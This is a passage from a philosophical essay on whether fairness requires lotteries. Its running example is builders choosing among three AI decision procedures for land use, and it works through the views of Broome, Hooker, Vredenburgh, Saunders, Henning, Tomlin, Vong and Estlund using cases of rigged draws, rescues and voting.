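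She considers an objection based on a view that Hooker and many other philosophers accept, that lotteries should only break ties. She thinks the objection is most convincing when there is only one decision to make. But suppose you have moderate kidney disease in a country with few transplants, where every hospital gives severe cases priority. A transplant would greatly improve your life, but you will never have a chance of one, however many kidneys the hospitals receive.

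She adds that the rules are often partly arbitrary. Another way of classifying the disease might have been just as acceptable and put a patient higher on the list. Giving every patient equal odds would be a bad solution, because patients with stronger claims under the published rules could complain that the hospitals had ignored those rules. Vredenburgh concludes that a weighted lottery best balances the two complaints.

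If everyone who dreams of playing in an orchestra has a tiny claim to a job in one, a weighted lottery could fill the orchestra with people who can't play. Vredenburgh answers that people don't need every job they might like in order to pursue their plans in life. She also allows the organizers to leave out very small claims for the sake of other people's claims or the general good.

Another objection, from Henning, is that arbitrary picking can be as good as a lottery. For example, a rescuer might save the person whose name comes first in the alphabet. Vredenburgh replies that if some claims are stronger than others, arbitrary picking won't give people chances in proportion to their claims, except by coincidence. Her reply is good, but it doesn't help the builders when all hundred claims are equal.

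### One draw for everyone

Most of these examples involve decisions that institutions make repeatedly, so someone who loses five lotteries for interviews can enter a sixth. But Petra can't enter another draw for the territory.

With only one draw, Jain and colleagues' argument about exclusion no longer supports a lottery. An equal draw between A, B and C would leave out 67 of the hundred people on average, compared with 40 if the AI followed A, so builders who wanted to leave out as few people as possible would not hold one. A draw can still give those 40 a chance, but more people will probably lose.

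Vredenburgh's point about arbitrary rules applies better. If the builders follow A, Petra can say that B was just as acceptable and would have given her a farm. Her case differs slightly from the kidney patient's because the hospitals' rules partly determine how strong the patient's claim is, while Petra's claim rests on her own interests. But in both cases an equally good rule would have helped the person who lost, and a lottery would have given that rule a chance of being chosen.

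It also matters that Petra has no alternative. Vredenburgh thinks a qualified applicant usually has a claim to *some* job, not to a job with any particular employer. She makes a possible exception for someone who can't afford to leave a small town with only one suitable job. Everyone in the territory is in that applicant's position, because there is only one AI.

The builders could regain some of the advantages of repetition by dividing the territory into ten districts and holding a separate draw for each. C has a 67% chance of losing a single equal draw, but its chance of losing all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. This is a rough way of dividing the land, so it has the same problems, such as farms that take water from the wild land next door. Holding a new draw for the whole territory every ten years would be less fair to the people who want wilderness, because if the AI builds cities in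 the first decade, it can't restore an old forest in the second.

### Is not knowing who will win already a lottery?

Suppose nobody knows yet whom A, B and C favor. The builders might say they can just follow A, since as far as anyone can tell, everyone is equally likely to be among the 60 people it favors.

Saunders's account of lotteries gives this some support, because he thinks equal chances can depend on what people know. If someone has already tossed a coin and covered it, calling heads or tails is still fair. Even a biased coin is fair if the caller doesn't know which side it favors. Similarly, people's values may settle what A will recommend before anyone runs it.

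He also accepts what he calls natural lotteries, in which people let an ordinary event decide. Two parents might agree that the father will name the baby if it is a boy and the mother if it is a girl. If food is falling from the sky and nobody can tell where it will land, it seems fair to let the nearest person keep it. But if it is clearly falling toward your neighbor's land, you can reasonably ask for a proper draw.

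But Saunders rejects natural lotteries that depend on who people are. Suppose a white child and a black child have equal claims to a school place, and the school always admits the white child. The black child has no chance of getting the place. Someone who imagines having an equal chance of being either child might still think that this treats them equally, but Saunders objects that no real person ever had that chance.

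Saunders makes a related point about schools that admit the children who live nearest. This would be fair if families could not move and schools were located at random, but richer parents can buy houses near the good schools. He was defending Brighton and Hove council's decision, in England, to allocate school places by lottery instead.

Following A without a draw looks more like these school policies than like the covered coin. A favors people because of their values, which often come from their upbringing and traditions. Hearing that the builders hadn't looked at the result would not comfort a woman who can guess that A won't favor her.

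Spiekermann would object even if she had no idea what A would recommend. His test is whether the result could easily have gone the other way. The covered coin passes, and so does a real draw, since it could easily have selected B. A's recommendation fails if it follows from values that people have held all their lives.

Saunders recommends artificial lotteries, such as drawing straws, partly because people will easily suspect bias in any method that depends on personal characteristics. The builders would face the same suspicion if they chose A and said they didn't know whom it favored. Saying this wouldn't excuse them from holding a draw. It would be false if they did know, and if they didn't, they would have no reason to expect A to favor more people than B or C, so as far as they could tell, a draw would do just as well on average.

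## If no one has a claim, can the draw still be fair or unfair?

The builders might be able to meet people's claims before they choose between procedures A, B and C. Suppose they add good homes and a nearby clinic to all three plans, along with a garden for anyone who wants one. Oskar can then get his dialysis and Petra can grow her vegetables whichever plan wins. Some people will still prefer cities, and others farms or wild land, but these are extras that the builders don't owe to anyone.

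Broome's reason for holding a lottery does not apply here, because there are no competing claims to treat in proportion to their strength. Yet if an engineer secretly rigged the draw so that the cities won, many people would call that unfair.

### Picking a good world

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, you choose when you take an option because you prefer it, and you pick when you take one without having a preference, as you might with identical cans of soup. Sunstein thinks life is full of picking, and that government officials are sometimes right to pick too.

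According to Ullmann-Margalit, a choice counts as picking when the reasons for each option are equally balanced, which can happen even when a great deal is at stake. If the builders had three excellent plans and no reason to prefer one, they would be picking, even though the result would shape the territory for a century.

A commenter in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's paper asked who cares if arbitrary reasons move us "from Good World #4 to Good World #36", as long as both are good. Yudkowsky had already written that it didn't matter which endpoint his procedure reached "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". He also wrote that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the fate of the species.

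This seems sensible. If a couple can't decide between two towns they would both love and move to the one with the earlier train, they haven't decided badly, and the arbitrariness alone doesn't wrong anyone. (Creel and Hellman likewise didn't think arbitrariness was what made hiring algorithms wrong.) Refusing to pick could be much worse. Another forum commenter thought it better to admit to making an arbitrary choice than to refuse to make one.

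But the worlds do have to be good for the people who will live in them. Yudkowsky allowed each endpoint to be the best by its own standard, which is a weaker condition. Someone who replied to the remark about numbered worlds objected that a place we would choose if we were wiser and nicer might not suit us as we are now. They also worried that combining two sensible moral views could produce an immoral one, and suggested going for whichever nice place is safest to reach. Anyone who follows that advice is choosing for a reason rather than picking.

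The reasons also have to be balanced, and in the original example they aren't. Suppose everyone whose favorite plan wins gains the same amount, so that A brings 60 units of benefit, B brings 30 and C brings 10. If nobody has a claim, little counts against choosing the plan with the largest total, so the builders should choose A. Denying that anyone has a claim therefore weakens the case for a draw. The totals would be equal if each of the 60 gained 1 unit from the cities, each of the 30 gained 2 from the farms and each of the 10 gained 6 from the wild land, because each plan would then bring 60 units.

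Nobody could measure benefits precisely enough to find an exact tie. But Henning thinks we can also pick when reasons are on a par or impossible to compare. Suppose someone adds a bandstand to the plan for farms. If the plans had been exactly tied, the bandstand would make farms the right choice. If that seems absurd, the plans were probably not exactly tied, though the builders still had no good reason to prefer one.

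### Why draw lots when you could just pick?

*The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from selecting by a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The builders could point at a plan, or set up a device and follow its result.

A lottery has some advantages that don't depend on anyone having a claim. It keeps bad reasons out of a decision, which Stone regards as the point of using one, and Saunders prefers lotteries to auctions because they exclude unjust influences. Henning accepts that a lottery can also be a practical way to reach a decision and can relieve people of a hard choice.

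Henning doubts that keeping bad reasons out requires equal chances, or any lottery at all. He adapts an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which a rescuer rolls a 365-sided die to pick a date and saves whoever has the next birthday after it. If one person's birthday is a week before the other's, that person has a 358/365 chance of being saved, or about 98%. The odds are very unequal, but the rescuer has no opportunity to act on a prejudice. Henning also imagines a rescuer who nearly always picks the person in the brightest shirt. He sees nothing wrong with that, because liking bright shirts doesn't involve thinking that some people are worth less than others.

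He agrees that racist and sexist biases are different and should be kept out. But he argues that a lottery may come too late to keep them out, because a sexist will probably fail to notice that a woman's claim is as strong as a man's. He thinks that someone who trusts the rescuer to recognize equal claims should usually trust her to pick between them.

The builders could go wrong in the same way. An engineer who loves cities might find fault with every good procedure that recommends farms, then hold an honest draw between the procedures that remain. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't make the draw useless. Other people can repeat a test to see whether procedure B really failed, whereas it is very hard to check why someone pointed at A. Henning is pessimistic about such checks, since racists have long misjudged even fairly objective features such as intelligence. His pessimism seems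 to me a reason for outsiders to run the tests before the draw.

### Three meanings of "fair"

People call a coin fair if it is equally likely to land heads or tails. This describes the device and leaves open whether anyone ought to use it. Henning usually uses "a fair lottery" in this sense, so he can deny that fairness requires a fair lottery without contradicting himself.

Broome, by contrast, uses "fair" to mean that claims are satisfied in proportion to their strength. Tossing a balanced coin is unfair in this sense if one person's claim is stronger than the other's.

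Hooker describes another meaning of fairness, which he calls formal fairness. It means applying a rule consistently and impartially. Suppose a sport bans players who bet against their own teams. Pete, Betty and Carla are caught and banned, but Joe escapes a ban because he is popular. This is unfair even if we have no theory of what players deserve, because the sport didn't apply its own rule to Joe.

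Formal fairness isn't always worth much. Hooker imagines a business club that excludes Jews and applies this rule to every applicant. If the club drew lots among the remaining applicants, the draw might be unbiased and the club would have followed its rule, but it would still have treated the people it excluded unfairly. Changing a rule can also break formal fairness for a good reason. In another of Hooker's examples, a man complains that the law let his grandfather acquire his wife's property when they married but no longer lets him do the same. The law has treated the two men differently, but fairness between husbands and wives matters more.

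Some people also use "fair" to mean morally right overall. Hooker thinks this is unfortunate, because we already have words for that and need "fair" for something narrower.

### Ines rigs the draw

Suppose the builders' internal rules call for a draw with equal odds among A, B and C. The builders haven't told the hundred people about the draw, and nobody has a claim to any of the plans. Ines, an engineer who likes cities, changes the software so that it always selects A.

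Other versions of the story help to separate the three meanings.

| What the builders do | Is the device unbiased? | Are claims treated in proportion? | Do they apply their rule impartially? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the equal draw honestly | Yes | There are none | Yes |
| Let Ines rig it | No | There are none | No |
| Adopt odds of 80%, 10% and 10%, and follow them | No | There are none | Yes |
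| Hold an "equal" draw with software that has an unnoticed fault and always selects A | No | There are none | Yes, as far as they know |
| Pick A without any rule or device | There isn't one | There are none | There isn't one |

On Broome's theory, Ines has not been unfair to anyone. Neither Petra nor Oskar had a claim to a particular plan, so neither received less of what the builders owed them than the other did. Someone might object that rigging a draw is one of the clearest examples of unfairness.

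It is certainly wrong, but mostly for reasons we can explain in other ways. Ines deceived her colleagues, broke a rule they relied on, and made a decision about a hundred people's surroundings that nobody had authorized her to make alone. Suppose instead that she is the only builder, has every right to pick, and rolls a die in private because she can't make up her mind. The die selects farms, but she realizes she would rather pick cities and ignores the result. Like cheating at solitaire, this may be a little silly, but it is hard to name anyone she has treated unfairly.

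The faulty software case also supports Broome. In a similar case from Henning, a rescuer tosses a coin to decide which of two people to save. Just before the rescue, scientists discover that the coin was heavily biased and the loser never really had a chance. Many people would think the loser could complain, although the rescuer acted in good faith. If the coin had decided only which of two equally healthy people got a seat with a better view, most of us probably wouldn't care much. So an unequal chance seems to matter much more when people have a claim to what is being allocated.

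Ines's own case may still be unfair in Hooker's formal sense, because she ignored a rule she was supposed to apply. We can accept that and also agree with Broome, since he and Hooker are talking about different things.

### Can you have a claim to be treated fairly?

A father takes his older daughter to the zoo but leaves the younger one behind. He doesn't owe either of them a trip. His choice still seems unfair to the younger daughter, and she seems to have a complaint that the girl next door, who wasn't invited either, doesn't have.

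The example comes from Tomlin's *On Fairness and Claims* (2012), which questions whether fairness is about claims in the way Broome thinks. Tomlin argues that if it were, fairness could not guide us in distributing things we don't owe to anyone or help determine which claims people ought to have. On that view, we also could not have a claim to be treated fairly, and treating us unfairly would not wrong us.

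On Broome's theory, we need to know people's claims before we can work out what is fair. If one of those claims were a claim to be treated fairly, we would also need to know what is fair before we could list the claims. Tomlin accepts that we may sometimes discover people's claims by asking what seems fair, but that concerns how we find out about the claims, not what explains them.

If Tomlin is right, Broome's requirement of fairness can't give people a claim to a fair choice when nobody has a claim to the result. Such a claim would need another source, such as a promise or people's right not to be dominated. Similarly, Henning argues that in rescue cases, someone who wants to show that we must hold a lottery can't simply assert that people have a claim to an equal chance, because that is what they need to prove.

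Broome has part of an answer. He holds that unfairness is "plainly an individual harm", as Tomlin quotes him, so he can say that the younger daughter, if she had a claim, would be worse off for being treated unfairly. But a harm isn't always a wrong. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the old bakery without wronging anyone.

Hooker denies that unfairness is even a harm in itself. He compares two lives that are nearly the same. One has slightly more pleasure, friendship, achievement and so on, but also includes some minor unfair treatment. He believes you would be better off with that life. I find this convincing for minor unfairness, although it doesn't settle whether unfair treatment wrongs you.

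A better reply for Broome is that the younger daughter does have a claim. Her father owes his children roughly equal treatment, so once he has given one of them a treat, the other has a claim to something comparable. The girl next door has no such claim because he isn't her father. Tomlin considers this reply and an alternative, on which the daughter has a claim to fair treatment itself, and the father is unfair to both girls but wrongs only his daughter. It seems more natural to say that he isn't unfair to the neighbor's child at all.

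If we accept the reply, a draw with no claimants is harder to find. Builders who have taken responsibility for all hundred people are more like the father than like a stranger. They might not owe Petra a landscape of farms, but once they have given Oskar the surroundings he likes best, she could ask for something comparable, though someone on another continent couldn't. So even if cities, farms and forests are extras, the builders can't show that nobody has a claim unless they also show that they have no duty to share extras evenly, or that each plan suits everyone about equally well.

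### Claims to a benefit and claims about the procedure

Two sailors, Abe and Bea, fall overboard in a storm, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain holds a lottery and Bea wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, Cal and Dot fall in as well.

Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, argues that people in such cases have both a *benefit claim* to the good itself, here a rescue, and a *procedural claim* to an appropriate chance of getting it. If Abe loses a fair lottery, his procedural claim has been satisfied, but he still has his benefit claim because he is still drowning.

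On Vong's reading of Broome, Abe has had his chance and drops out, and the captain should hold a second lottery among Bea, Cal and Dot. Vong objects that this rewards people for falling in late. Abe and Bea would each have had to win twice, so their overall chances are ½ × ⅓ = ⅙ each, while Cal and Dot have ⅓ each. Vong would ignore the first lottery and hold a new one among all four.

Broome replied that this is unfair to Bea, because her win counts for nothing. If sailors kept falling in, she could win every lottery except the last and still drown. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, agrees with him and develops his suggestion for adjusting the odds. Bea gets the chance Abe would have had in the second lottery as well as her own, so she has a one-half chance while Cal and Dot have one-quarter each.

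| Second lottery | Abe's and Bea's overall chances | Cal's and Dot's overall chances | Bea's chance after her win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea, Cal and Dot, with equal odds | 1/6 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 |
| All four, with equal odds | 1/4 each | 1/4 each | 1/4 |
| Bea with double odds, Cal and Dot | 1/4 each | 1/4 each | 1/2 |

If a fifth sailor falls in after Bea's second win, Le Blevennec would give Bea a 4/5 chance and the newcomer 1/5. Each of the original four would have had an overall chance of 1/4 × 4/5 = 1/5, the same as the fifth.

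Vong denies that winning gives Bea a special claim. In Vong's example, Bea wins a defective buoy that would save her life but make the rescue more stressful. The captain then finds a good buoy, throws it to Bea and gives the defective one to Abe. It would be absurd for Bea to complain that she didn't get the buoy she won. Le Blevennec reverses the case so that Bea wins the good buoy but the captain gives her the defective one. Here she might well ask why Abe got hers. Le Blevennec concludes that in both cases Bea has a claim to the particular buoy she won, but in Vong's she has a much better reason not to complain. This implies that if the buoys differ only in color, Bea still has some reason to complain about getting the blue one instead of the red one she won. That is odd, but it is easier to accept than the idea that winning makes no difference.

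Piller counts Vong among the critics who misread Broome as treating a chance at the benefit as a substitute for it. On Piller's own reading, Abe's claim to the buoy is still as unmet after he loses the lottery as it was before. Broome would therefore need another reason to leave Abe out of the second lottery, and the equal overall chances in Le Blevennec's version may provide one.

The distinction between the two kinds of claim doesn't help much if nobody has a claim to any plan. Abe has a procedural claim because he needs the buoy, whereas a passenger who is safe on deck has no claim to a chance of getting it. Vong imagines that a manufacturer gives a luxury holiday to anyone saved by one of its buoys. He thinks the holiday doesn't affect whether the sailors' claims are satisfied, because they have no claim to it, though it could affect what the captain should do overall. If there were enough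 buoys for everyone, the captain presumably wouldn't owe the sailors a lottery for the one that comes with the holiday. The plans' extras are like the holiday, unless the builders have a duty to share them evenly.

### What happens when the builders announce a draw?

Nobody has a claim to the hamper at a village raffle, but once you buy a ticket, the organizer owes you an honest draw. If she gives the hamper to her cousin instead, you have a complaint that you wouldn't have had if she had given it to him without selling tickets.

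Hooker shows how an agreement can change what is fair in sport. Making the best horse carry extra weight seems unfair if a race is supposed to test the horses' ability. If all the owners agree to it, however, it is fair to the owners. (He adds that some people think the relevant parties are the horses.)

Suppose the builders tell the hundred people that they will draw A, B or C with equal odds, and people stop campaigning for their favorite plans because of this. The announcement works like a promise, so people now have a claim to the draw even though they had no claim to cities, farms or wild land.

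If Ines rigs this draw, she wrongs them. Whether she is also unfair in Broome's sense depends on what the builders promised. If they promised everyone an honest draw, she has broken that promise to all hundred people equally, including the 60 who get their cities. This is like burning the money you owe Jack and Jill, which Broome would call wrong but not unfair. If the builders promised each person a one-third chance of the plan she likes, the 60 got a chance of 1 and the other 40 got none, which is unfair even on Broome's theory. Most of the hundred would probably take the announcement as a promise about their own chances. On Hooker's amended theory, the rigging is unfair either way, because the builders could have kept their promise to everyone.

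The draw can then create a claim to a particular result. Suppose it selects B. If Le Blevennec is right about the buoy, the 30 people who like farms have a claim to farms, because the builders announced that the draw would decide which plan to follow. The builders can't hold another draw just because 70 people are disappointed.

The builders could carelessly promise chances that add up to more than 100%. They might tell the 60 that A has a one-half chance, the 30 that B has a one-half chance and the 10 that C has a one-quarter chance, for a total of 125%. Hooker describes a man with a similar problem, who agreed to pay Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600. If neither agreement takes priority, he should pay each of them half of what he promised, so Jack gets £200 and Jill gets £400. If we treat the promised chances like debts, the builders should multiply each by 0.8, which gives 40%,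 40% and 20%.

None of this shows that the builders should have promised equal odds. If they had announced odds of 80%, 10% and 10%, and people had accepted them, an honest draw at those odds would also have kept the promise. So builders who haven't yet promised any odds can't defend equal odds by pointing to a promise.

### A chance or a say?

People often defend democratic voting as a fair procedure that treats voters equally. The political philosopher David Estlund objects that tossing a coin between two options is also fair, but nobody proposes to replace elections with coin tosses. He argues that if fairness were all we wanted, we would have no reason to prefer voting. He thinks the difference is that voting is more likely to reach a decision that is just regardless of the procedure that produced it.

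Defenders of fair procedures can reply more simply that voting tends to select what most people think best, while a coin doesn't. This reply doesn't assume that voters are good at discovering what justice demands. It also fits Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that always gives an answer, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds whenever a voter moves toward one of the options in a close contest. A coin toss also treats both options alike, but it treats voters alike only in the sense that none of them can affect the result.

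Voting can also pick a compromise that a draw between people's favorites would miss. Suppose five people rank four plans, and a plan gets 3 points each time someone ranks it first, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last.

| | Cities | Farms | Wild land | Small towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second voters (each) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third and fourth voters (each) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fifth voter | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
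| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

Small towns win even though they are nobody's first choice, and they would beat each of the other plans in a direct vote. If the builders instead drew one person's name and followed her first choice, small towns would have no chance.

In the builders' case, if A, B and C are all good and the reasons for them are balanced, there may be no answer more just than the others for voters to discover. Estlund's explanation would then give no reason to prefer a vote to a coin toss. On the simpler reply, a vote would still be better because it would show which plan most people want.

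People can have a claim to be asked without having a claim to any particular result. Members of a sailing club have no claim to a blue clubhouse. But if the treasurer tosses a coin between red and blue, they can reasonably object that it was their clubhouse and nobody consulted them. Telling them that blue had a 50% chance wouldn't answer that objection. The hundred people could object to a draw between A, B and C for the same reason, even if nobody rigged it and all three plans were good.

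A vote has its own problem if the same people always lose. The 10 who want wild land may have a say in every decision and never get their way. If they have claims to what they want, Broome's reason for giving them a chance applies again. If they don't, their repeated losses may still be a good reason for the majority to be generous.

The builders would also have to decide how to count the votes, which is what A, B and C disagree about. An ordinary election would use A's rule, one vote per person, to choose among all three. A could still lose, because 45 people endorsed B's method and only 20 endorsed A's. But members of small traditions, who would have more influence under B's rule, could object that the builders had already taken a side.

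A draw doesn't have to favor any of the three ways of counting votes, which is an advantage when people can't agree on one. The hundred people could also decide together to hold a draw and agree on the odds beforehand. The builders would then have asked Petra first, though she might still lose.
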